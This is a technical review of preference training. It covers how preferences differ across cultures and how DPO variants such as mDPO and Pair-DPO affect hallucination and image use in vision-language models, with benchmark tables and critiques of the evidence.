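Guo and colleagues found strong agreement between raters from the same culture, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) also report strong agreement for *IndoPref*, a preference dataset that Indonesian speakers wrote from scratch. Neither result measures how much cultures differ, because that requires people from different countries to rank the same answers. Only two Arab annotators produced CARE's main Arabic ratings, which is too few to represent a whole culture.

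### Are most preferences shared?

One can reply that preference shift is rare, because people everywhere want accurate and clear answers. Native speakers agreed strongly with the English labels in Gureja and colleagues' translated benchmark, which is good evidence for this.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether values also vary less than one might think. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday requests such as help with a wedding toast. For each request, participants chose among four answers: Llama 3.3's default answer, a balanced one, and two that reflected opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning.

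Preferences varied widely within every country, but the main value differences found in international surveys did not explain the variation between countries. In all five countries, people's average preferences clustered around the balanced answer. This suggests that nationality matters less often in ordinary use than the alcohol example implies. Zhang and colleagues warn against assuming that social surveys predict what people want from a chatbot.

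Americans chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The survey doesn't show why the rates differ.

Preferences can also agree on average but differ sharply on a few subjects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 English pairs concern alcohol, religion and family, and most people in the new country would reverse all 20 labels. The labels would still be 98% correct, so an average score would barely show a problem, but the model would learn the wrong ranking on all three subjects. The reply therefore supports using English pairs for tasks such as explaining a bus timetable, but not for moral or religious advice.

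Preferences also vary within countries, which limits how much native labels can help. If 86% of Jordanians prefer one answer, training on the majority's choice still gives the other 14% an answer they consider worse.

Better labels may not help if the answers in each pair are too similar. A religious person who tells a chatbot about a bereavement might prefer a reply that mentions faith, but can't express that preference if both answers are secular. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs according to a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on them. DPO hardly moved the models towards that value when the answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 models. When a single model was instructed to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, win rates against the original models rose from about 50% to between 70% and 90% for DPO and other fine-tuning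 methods.

They used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons from the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people ranked the same answers, so researchers can measure disagreement directly instead of inferring it from opinion polls.

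## Training a vision-language model with its images removed

A vision-language model may learn which answers sound better without learning anything from the images. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by running DPO twice on the same image preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two resulting models did about equally well on questions about photographs.

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a dataset of image questions with answers from 12 vision-language models. For the control, they deleted every image but kept the questions, answers and labels. They tested the models trained with and without images on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about photographs. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 and decides whether it contains a hallucination.

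Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28. Wang and colleagues give the score of the model trained without images only in a plot, but they describe it as similar or even slightly better. If the model had learned by checking answers against the images, removing them should have eliminated the gain.

However, the gain with images was small to begin with. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 2, the average over 96 questions has a standard error of about 0.2, so an increase of 0.17 could easily be due to chance. The control would be more convincing if DPO had clearly improved the model with images and improved it just as much without them.

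### How the loss can fall without the image

Suppose the prompt in a training pair is to describe a photograph of a kitchen. The chosen answer is "A kitchen with a table and two chairs", and the rejected one is "A cosy kitchen where a family has just had breakfast". The model could learn to check whether the photograph shows a family. It could also lower the loss without using the photograph, by learning to avoid speculation.

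Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, separate a model's preference between two answers into a part that comes from the text and a part that comes from the image. The same separation works for DPO's margin. Write $\rho(y \mid \mathcal{I})$ for an answer's log ratio when both the trained model and the reference model see the image, and $\rho(y)$ for its log ratio when both see only the question. Then

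$$\beta\big[\rho(y_w \mid \mathcal{I}) - \rho(y_l \mid \mathcal{I})\big] = \underbrace{\beta\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big]}_{\text{text part}} + \;\text{image part}$$

The image's contribution to the margin is the margin with the image minus the margin without it. With beta set to 0.1, the table compares a model that learned only from the wording with one that learned only from the image.

| Model and input | Log ratio, chosen | Log ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
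|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned wording, image shown | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Learned wording, image removed | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Learned from image, image shown | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Learned from image, image removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Ordinary DPO always shows the image, so both models have a training loss of 0.474. Only removing the image reveals the difference between them.

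The first model learned what Wang and colleagues call an unconditional preference, one that does not depend on the image. The model may still use the image, however. Log ratios measure changes from the reference model, so an image part of zero means that preference training did not change the image's influence on this choice.

Once the model has learned the difference in wording, training also pushes it less to use the picture, because a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows, however the model achieved that margin. At a margin of three, the weight is about a tenth of its starting value.

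Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, measured how DPO changed the gap in normalised log-probability between accurate and hallucinated answers. The gap grew by 0.44 with the image and by 0.53 without it. By this measure, the text accounts for the whole improvement, and the image's contribution shrank slightly.

Feng and colleagues examined LLaVA's internal representations of 200 images, some intact and some with important parts removed. The representations of the two groups largely overlapped before and after DPO. This fits the same explanation but is weaker evidence, because a model may be able to distinguish an image from its altered copy even if the two groups overlap.

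### The three terms of mDPO

Wang and colleagues' alternative, mDPO, keeps the ordinary loss and adds two terms. If $\mathcal{I}'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original image, the loss for one pair is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = &-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w\mid\mathcal{I})-\beta\rho(y_l\mid\mathcal{I})\big)\\
&-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w\mid\mathcal{I})-\beta\rho(y_w\mid\mathcal{I}')\big)\\
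&-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w\mid\mathcal{I})-\delta\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the DPO loss. The second line compares the chosen answer's log ratio on the original image with its log ratio on the crop. Both sides use the same answer, so the comparison can't depend on differences in wording. If a model has learned only wording, its log ratio is the same on both images, for example +2, and this term stays at 0.693, its value before training. If the log ratio is +2 on the original and 0 on the crop, the term falls to 0.598.

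The third line is an anchor, which discourages the model from making the chosen answer less likely. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero. The anchor loss is then 0.913 in case B of the first section's worked example, where the chosen answer had a log ratio of −4, and 0.598 in case A, where the log ratio was +2. The anchor pushes the reward towards positive values but does not guarantee them, although Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing the reward to be positive.

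The second term has a weaker theoretical basis than ordinary DPO. The original image and the crop make two different prompts, so their values of $Z$ do not cancel as they do in DPO. mDPO leaves them out anyway, so only its results can justify this term.

### Fewer hallucinations, but fewer objects mentioned

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 on the same 10,000 pairs. Besides MMHalBench, they tested the models on Object HalBench and AMBER, which compare the objects in a model's description with those in the image. All columns except the first show percentages.

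| Model | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench, hallucinated answers | Object HalBench, hallucinated answers | AMBER, hallucinated answers | AMBER, objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, original | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA 7B, original | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
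| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

mDPO produced fewer hallucinated answers than DPO in every comparison. The MMHalBench rates have standard errors of about five points, so LLaVA's rise from 57% to 65% under DPO may be chance, as may its fall to 54% under mDPO. The improvements on the two larger benchmarks are clearer.

After mDPO, Bunny mentioned fewer of the objects in the AMBER images, so it may have made fewer errors partly because it said less. But the share of objects it mentioned that weren't in the image halved, from 9.8% to 4.9%, so shorter or more cautious descriptions are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

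Human experts compared Bunny's MMHalBench answers after DPO training with its answers after mDPO training. They judged the mDPO answer better or equally good in 89% of cases and the DPO answer better in 11%.

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, questions with a false premise, such as asking the colour of an object that isn't in the image. On these, Bunny scored 0.83 originally, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. On the other seven types, mDPO's average lead was about 0.4 points. Each type has only 12 questions.

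To see which terms mattered, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with each addition separately.

| Loss | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench, hallucinated answers | Object HalBench, hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three terms | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor. Together they raised the score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains, although differences this small are uncertain on 96 questions.

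The choice of comparison image also mattered. When Wang and colleagues used unrelated photographs instead of crops, the rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 40.7%. They suggest that an unrelated photograph is too easy to recognise, because the model can tell that it shows a different scene without checking any of the details in the answer.

### Do newer models show the same weakness?

Later studies have tried several other ways of comparing images, some of them on newer models. The most relevant cover multi-negative sampling, oriented pickup optimisation, HII-DPO and pathology slides. None of their main comparisons repeats the control of training a model with DPO on the same pairs without images. These studies can show whether comparing images helps, but the evidence that ordinary DPO gains nothing from the images still comes mainly from one run of a 3B model.

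In multi-negative sampling, the model compares the original image with several others at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, used three comparison images $\mathcal{I}_i$ and the loss

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\rho(y_w\mid\mathcal{I}_i)-\beta\rho(y_w\mid\mathcal{I})\big)\Big)$$

This loss is the second term of mDPO when there is only one comparison image. The researchers selected images that differed from the original in, for example, an object, a colour or the setting, and combined this loss with ordinary DPO. They trained on about 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human feedback on particular segments of answers. The table gives the MMHalBench score and the percentage of hallucinated answers, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

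| Model | Original | DPO | mDPO | Multi-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 2.78 / 51.0 | 3.29 / 37.5 | 2.99 / 49.8 | 3.51 / 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 4.20 / 22.3 | 4.50 / 18.8 | 4.47 / 21.3 | 4.61 / 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 4.61 / 18.1 | 4.92 / 11.5 | 5.01 / 14.9 | 5.05 / 11.5 |

Here ordinary DPO reduced hallucinations in all three models, and by more than mDPO did. So Wang and colleagues' poor results with DPO don't hold for every dataset. The comparison may be unfair to mDPO, which kept its original beta of 0.1. Li and colleagues found that their own method worked best with a beta between 0.45 and 0.75 and did worse at 0.1. DPO's success also doesn't show that the models learned from the pictures, because making fewer risky claims could reduce hallucinations.

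Zou and colleagues' method, oriented pickup optimisation, ranks three versions of the same image: one that magnifies the region that gets most of the model's attention, the original, and one with added noise. Training makes the chosen answer's log ratio highest for the magnified version and lowest for the noisy one. They developed the method after noticing that a model's attention often falls on the right part of the picture even when its answer is wrong. Magnifying that part raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 49.3% to 58.1% without any training.

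The benefit of comparing images varied between models. In LLaVA-NeXT, DPO raised the share of hallucinated answers on MMHalBench from 40.6% to 45.8%, while mDPO left it at 40.6% and the new method lowered it to 39.5%. On AMBER, the share fell from 49.7% to 38.3% with DPO, 28.6% with mDPO and 26.4% with the new method. Qwen2.5-VL's rate on MMHalBench hardly changed, going from 27.5% originally to 27.0% after DPO, 27.2% after mDPO and 25.4% after the new method. The first three of these rates differ by less than one answer in 96.

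Zou and colleagues say they tested every preference method in the same way, but many of their LLaVA-1.5 figures for DPO and mDPO match Wang and colleagues' to the last digit, so those figures may not be an independent replication.

It is also unclear whether the new method works by making the model rely more on the image. Training widened the gap between accurate and hallucinated answers by 0.50 with the image and 0.51 without it, so the image's contribution did not increase. Magnifying the regions the model attended to cut LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 11.3% to 4.3%. Deliberately magnifying irrelevant regions achieved more than half of that reduction, lowering the rate to 7.5%.

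DPO can make a model favour text over images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicts between text and images. The original model strongly favoured whichever came second. After DPO on 1,834 pairs involving misleading images, the model followed such images less often overall, but when the text came second, it favoured the text more strongly than before.

### Altered images that still fit the answer

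Cropping or editing an image often leaves much of the chosen answer true. Suppose the answer mentions a fridge and a sink, and an edit removes only the sink. The image comparison still lowers the probability of the whole answer on the edited image, including the correct statement about the fridge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, argue that this makes models too cautious and damages knowledge they already had. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5 7B's score on questions about text in images fell from 58.2% to 47.3% after mDPO.

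Their main method trains on edited images with the ordinary DPO loss, without comparing them with the originals. They mask an object that models tend to predict in a scene, such as a sink in a kitchen, and keep the images for which the model mentions the missing object in at least half of its descriptions. The model then generates the answers for the preference pairs, in which the chosen sentence describes only what is visible and the rejected one mentions something absent.

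On about 800 test images with a masked object, LLaVA-1.5 7B mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions before preference training, 53.2% after mDPO and 18.8% after HII-DPO. When asked directly whether the object was visible, it wrongly said yes 52.2% of the time before preference training, 50.7% after mDPO and 28.1% after HII-DPO.

The correct answer to every direct question in this test is "no", so a model that had simply become less likely to say "yes" would also improve. The training pairs have a similar weakness, because a model could lower its loss by mentioning fewer typical objects without using the image. LLaVA's stable scores on general image questions are evidence against a large drop in ability, but they don't rule out this shortcut. Training the model with the images removed would have tested for it directly.

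Yang and colleagues also added their edited images to another method's training data in an mDPO-style comparison. The share of descriptions that mentioned the masked object fell from 38.8% to 8.6%. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points, much less than mDPO's drop on questions about text.

In *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) remove the image only when generating an extra rejected answer, and they use no altered images. Training then discourages what the model would have said without seeing the picture.

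### Separating evidence from prior expectation

A medical model can often give the right answer without looking at the patient's tissue, by naming the most common finding. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, measured this by giving pathology models either a tissue slide or a blank image. They built a benchmark of 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 slides, and tested SlideChat, an existing pathology model, on a subset that general models usually got wrong without seeing the slide. SlideChat answered 44.7% correctly with the slides and 41.0% with blank images, so the slides added only 3.7 points.

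Zhang and colleagues then trained their own model, PairSlide, with a loss called Pair-DPO. It uses two real slides, $A$ and $B$, whose pathology reports give opposite answers to the same question. The slides come from different patients with the same type of cancer, and the same institution supplied both. If $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the correct answers, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_A\mid A)-\beta\rho(y_A\mid B)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_B\mid B)-\beta\rho(y_B\mid A)\big)$$

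If a model only learns to say "present" more often, that answer's log ratio rises equally on both slides and the loss doesn't change. The answer is also false for the second slide, at least according to its report, whereas it might still be true for a crop.

PairSlide answered 67.4% of the same subset correctly with the slides and 57.8% with blank images, so the slides added 9.6 points. The paper's summary reports a gain of 15.29% from image evidence, but this is a composite score that divides the 9.6-point gain by the room for improvement above the blank-image score and multiplies the result by accuracy.

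To isolate the effect of the loss, the researchers trained copies of one model with different losses for the same number of steps. The composite score was 12.6 after further supervised training, 13.9 with a version of mDPO that removed parts of the slide, and 15.3 with Pair-DPO, but the 95% intervals overlap widely. The evidence is clearer that Pair-DPO made the model's answer probabilities change more from one slide to the other, though a larger change is not always in the right direction.

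These tests remove the image after training, whereas Wang and colleagues removed it during training. A blank-image test shows whether the finished model uses the image, but not whether preference training taught it to. The pathology comparison also doesn't include a model trained with ordinary DPO.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight general vision-language models using NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two photographs that require different answers. A model scores only if it answers two questions correctly for both photographs, so a model that ignores the images scores zero. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

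| Model | Original | Supervised training | Supervised training and Pair-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 8.4% | 18.4% | 21.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 14.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 25.3% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 31.1% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 30.3% | 38.9% | 39.8% |

Supervised training on the paired photographs produced most of the improvement. Pair-DPO added 2.7 and 4.3 points for the two LLaVA models but less than one point for the three newer ones. A loss designed for comparing images may matter less for current models, at least when the data already pairs each question with photographs that require different answers.

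Such data can also remove the wording shortcut from ordinary DPO. Suppose the training set includes both photographs, and the answer chosen for one is rejected for the other. A model that ignores the images and has a margin of $m$ on the first pair has a margin of $-m$ on the second. Its average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)\;\ge\;\log 2\approx 0.693$$

so it can't do better than before training. Zhang and colleagues tested a loss that ranks the two answers in this symmetrical way. It scored below further supervised training in seven of the eight models, which suggests that removing the shortcut is not enough to make preference training useful.

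## How the source of image preference pairs changes the result

Research on DPO for vision-language models often introduces new preference pairs, a new loss and a different model together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced an improvement. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo et al., 2024) kept the same model, LLaVA 1.6 7B, and changed one part of the training at a time. The pairs that reduced hallucination most on one test also made the model much less helpful.

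### Three datasets, one model

The researchers compared three published datasets:

- VLFeedback has 80,000 prompts with answers from 12 vision-language models, ranked by GPT-4V. Wang and colleagues took their mDPO training pairs from it.
- POVID has 17,000 pairs. Each chosen answer comes from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data, and the rejected answer is the same text with mistakes inserted by GPT-4V.
- RLHF-V has 5,700 pairs. People corrected mistakes in answers from Muffin and other models, so the correction is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one.

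To remove the effect of dataset size, they also trained on 5,000 pairs from each dataset. In the table, POPE is accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. MMHal-V is a version of MMHalBench in which the judge, GPT-4o, sees the image. LLaVA-Bench scores how helpful open-ended answers are, and MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning. Object recall is the percentage of an image's known objects that the model mentions when describing it.

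| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 43.9 | 66.7 |

Training on RLHF-V gave the best MMHal-V score but lowered all the other scores. The model's answers also included fewer objects, which may have prevented some errors. The full VLFeedback dataset raised helpfulness by almost ten points but made the model worse at the yes/no questions. No dataset improved the MM-Vet score.

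Small differences in these scores mean little, because MMHal-V has only 96 questions and the paper gives the original model's LLaVA-Bench score as 80.9 in most places but 79.0 in one.

### Offline, online and mixed training

In the online version, LLaVA 1.6 7B generated new answers during training and LLaVA 1.6 34B chose between them. Mixed training used an online pair half the time and a dataset pair the other half.

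| Dataset and method | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID, offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID, online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| POVID, mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V, offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V, online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 | 67.8 |

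With RLHF-V's prompts, online training matched the MMHal-V score of offline training and avoided most of the loss in helpfulness. With POVID's prompts, online training preserved helpfulness but lost the gains in POPE and object recall, while mixed training kept both the helpfulness and the gains.

These results also depend on the judge. When the 7B model judged its own answers to POVID's prompts, its MMHal-V score was 2.72, no better than before training, and its MM-Vet score fell to 40.7.

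### Who should write the answers?

To study the chosen and rejected answers separately, Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and replaced each rejected answer with a copy of the chosen one to which GPT-4 had added plausible errors. MMHal-V scores rose from 3.00 to 3.33 and LLaVA-Bench scores from 83.1 to 86.7, but MM-Vet scores fell from 43.2 to 38.0.

They then compared chosen answers from GPT-4V with chosen answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B, a weaker model than the one they were training. Training on the weaker model's answers worked at least as well, with a LLaVA-Bench score of 88.6 against 86.8 and almost identical MMHal-V scores. The experiment still relied on a strong model to judge the answers, because GPT-4V had ranked each of them as the best available for its prompt.

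### Making rejected answers by hiding the image

The researchers also developed a way to make rejected answers without annotators or another vision-language model. They hide most of the image and have the model complete a correct answer, so it has to guess.

In one example, the question is what colour a jetliner is, and the correct answer is "The jetliner in the image is blue and red." The procedure keeps the opening words, "The jetliner in the image is", and blocks the model's attention to a random 99% of the image's feature vectors. The model completes the sentence with "white", a common colour for airliners. This plausible but false sentence becomes the rejected answer.

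With the whole image visible, the model wrote "red and blue", which is correct, so the pair would be useless. To catch such cases, a small text model compares the meaning of the completion with that of the correct answer. If they are too similar, the procedure tries again with a new mask and cutting point, up to five times in all. On the last try, the model writes the whole answer itself.

Adding noise to the picture worked less well. In the jetliner example, heavy noise led the model to describe pixelation, and training on such a pair teaches it about blurred pictures rather than colours.

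On 5,000 POVID prompts, the method scored higher than using GPT-4V's inserted mistakes, with 86.3 versus 81.9 on LLaVA-Bench and 75.6 versus 71.8 on object recall. But its MMHal-V score was 2.71, slightly below the original model's 2.75. Generating the rejected answers during training, instead of beforehand, raised that score to 2.99. The method needs few resources and keeps the model helpful, but the evidence that it reduces hallucination in open-ended answers is weak.

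### Learning from another model's mistakes

Most of these datasets involve response shift, because their answers differ from those the trained model would write. Suppose Muffin tends to invent people in street scenes, while LLaVA tends to miscount chairs. Training LLaVA on Muffin's mistakes makes invented people less likely but doesn't directly correct the miscounting. Hiding the image avoids this problem because LLaVA produces the mistakes itself.

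Chosen answers can also be too unfamiliar to the model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, point out that DPO may stop learning from an off-policy answer long before the model would write it. Suppose training raises a corrected answer's log-probability from −100 under the reference model to −60. With a beta of 0.1, this adds 4 to the margin. If nothing else changes, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.018, even though the answer, with probability $e^{-60}$, is still far too unlikely to appear.

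They go further and claim that DPO can never learn an answer whose probability under the reference model is near zero. This is true only if the probability is exactly zero. Otherwise, a large enough reward can make the answer likely.

In their remedy, OPA-DPO, GPT-4V first corrects the model's own answers with as few changes as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on these corrections and on reference answers makes the model more likely to produce both. DPO then starts from the fine-tuned model, with added terms like those in mDPO. The table shows the effect of each stage on LLaVA-1.5, using 4,800 training examples. All figures are percentages.

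| Model and measure | Original | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, hallucinated answers on AMBER | 34.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 11.6 |
| 7B, hallucinated answers on Object HalBench | 55.7 | 28.0 | 23.0 | 13.0 |
| 7B, objects covered on AMBER | 51.6 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 47.9 |
| 13B, hallucinated answers on AMBER | 31.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 12.8 |
| 13B, hallucinated answers on Object HalBench | 51.0 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 16.3 |
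| 13B, objects covered on AMBER | 51.9 | 54.1 | 50.4 | 48.3 |

Yang and colleagues stress that the hallucination rate roughly doubles without the fine-tuning. This doesn't show that fine-tuning makes DPO more effective, because fine-tuning also reduces hallucination by itself. On AMBER, DPO lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate by 12.1 points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it. The 13B results fit their explanation better, since DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points without fine-tuning and by 8.6 points after it.

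Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, use only answers from the model they are training. A classifier, which also sees a reference answer, estimates whether each of the model's answers contains a hallucination. The cleanest answer becomes the chosen one and the worst the rejected one. The researchers drop any prompt whose answers are all clean or all hallucinated. After several rounds, this method cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate by 50.8% on MMHalBench and by an average of 79.5% on Object HalBench.

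They also offer a proof that off-policy training leaves a model's most likely hallucination in place. But the proof compares the hallucinated word only with correct words outside the training pair. It leaves out the correct word that training directly makes more likely, so it does not show that off-policy pairs can't fix the mistake.

Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to make on-policy pairs. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) reports that a model's corrections of its own answers are much closer to its usual writing than GPT-4V's corrections are. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes using an object detector, instead of a stronger language model, to judge the answers.

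### Cues in the wording

Some pairs contain differences in wording that have little to do with the image. Amirloo and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained separate reward models on POVID and RLHF-V. The POVID reward model, based on LLaVA 1.5 7B, ranked 99% of held-out POVID pairs correctly but 24% of RLHF-V pairs. The RLHF-V reward model scored 86% on its own dataset and 12% on POVID. Guessing would score 50% on either dataset.

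The likely reason is that the edited answer is the worse one in POVID but the better one in RLHF-V. A reward model that had learned to recognise edited text would do well on the dataset it was trained on and very badly on the other.

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, tried to remove such cues by having GPT-4o turn correct answers into false ones, changing only the relevant words. For example, it changed "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image". On average, the two answers in a pair were 6 word edits apart, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier datasets, and their lengths differed by 3 tokens, compared with 15 to 27.

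With DPO, the model soon ranked all the POVID training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the new pairs rose more gradually. This suggests that the researchers removed some easy cues. However, every new pair still contained an original answer and an edited one, so the model might have learned to recognise GPT-4o's edits. Training on the same pairs without images would have tested for this.

### Giving less weight to easy pairs

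DPO can also learn more from pairs whose answers are easy to tell apart. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) estimated each pair's difficulty from how well CLIP scored its answers as matching the image and how likely LLaVA was to generate them. On held-out pairs, ordinary DPO increased the margins of easy pairs more than those of hard ones.

Their method multiplies the margin $m$ by a factor $\hat\beta$, which ranges from about 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest:

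$$-\log\sigma(\hat\beta m), \qquad \text{with weight } \hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta m)$$

This gives easy pairs less weight, as the researchers describe, but only later in training. At a margin of zero, the easiest pairs have a weight of 1 and the hardest 0.5. The order reverses at a margin of about 0.9, and at a margin of 2 the easiest pairs have a weight of 0.04 and the hardest 0.12. The model therefore learns easy pairs quickly, after which they have little effect on training.

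Each cell below gives the original score, the score after DPO and the score after the weighted version. GQA and SEED-Bench test general image understanding.

| Model | Hallucinated answers on AMBER, % | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 36.4 / 35.7 / 28.0 | 62.0 / 45.3 / 59.8 | 66.1 / 57.8 / 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 33.9 / 45.7 / 32.2 | 63.0 / 60.9 / 61.5 | 67.5 / 53.5 / 61.4 |
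| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 70.4 / 59.0 / 51.8 | 59.6 / 55.0 / 59.2 | 75.8 / 73.7 / 75.6 |

Weighting helped throughout but never fully restored the general scores. The largest difference, on GQA, is also the least reliable, because the DPO figures for LLaVA-1.5 7B come from a model that another team trained and released.

To test whether models learn less from easy pairs, Qiu and colleagues trained separate models on quarters of the data, grouped by difficulty. When they measured difficulty with CLIP, training on the hardest quarter reduced hallucinated answers on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 41.3%, while training on the easiest reduced them only to 52.7%. When they used LLaVA's probabilities instead, there was no clear trend, so the benefit of hard pairs depends on the measure of difficulty.

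*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) applies a similar idea to individual tokens. Suppose the correct answer mentions ships, but the model would predict "buildings" from a blurred copy of the photograph. If it still scores "buildings" above "ships" when given the sharp image, it is using the picture too little. Training then gives "ships" extra weight, up to 30% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. In rejected answers, the method reduces the penalty on some words that depend strongly on the image, so that the model doesn't unlearn what it recognises correctly.

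With RLHF-V's pairs, LLaVA-1.5 7B hallucinated in 22.9% of AMBER answers after DPO and 17.4% after the new method. With RLAIF-V, which Yang and colleagues say was built from the model's own answers, the rates were 13.4% and 12.5%. Changing the dataset reduced hallucination more than changing the loss, but RLAIF-V has almost three times as many pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested only for hallucination. On one of those tests, AMBER's yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-VL 3B's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.2% after DPO and to 85.1% after the new method, because the model answered "yes" less often.

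### Do the gains extend to other tasks?

Hallucination tests often resemble the training data. POPE and Object HalBench use photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, as do the LLaVA prompts used in POVID's training data. Improvements are usually smaller on tests that differ more from the training pairs. In Apple's experiments, no form of DPO raised the GQA score, or accuracy on questions about text in images, by more than 0.6 points.

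Wadhawan and colleagues ran a broader set of tests after training on 30,000 of their pairs. The table gives scores before and after DPO.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, open-ended answers | 64.8 → 76.2 | 101.4 → 101.5 |
| CV-Bench, counting and spatial questions | 62.1 → 62.9 | 80.1 → 81.1 |
| NaturalBench, paired photographs | 12.7 → 14.5 | 32.0 → 32.8 |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | 30.1 → 30.8 | 58.6 → 59.8 |
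| MMMU, academic subjects | 35.4 → 35.7 | 50.9 → 50.6 |
| POPE, object questions | 85.9 → 85.4 | 86.3 → 86.9 |

The gains extend beyond hallucination, even to mathematics, which the preference pairs did not cover. They are small, though, except for LLaVA's improvement in open-ended answers, and MMMU scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered all ten benchmark scores in all six models the researchers tested, so the gains depended on the contrast with the rejected answers.

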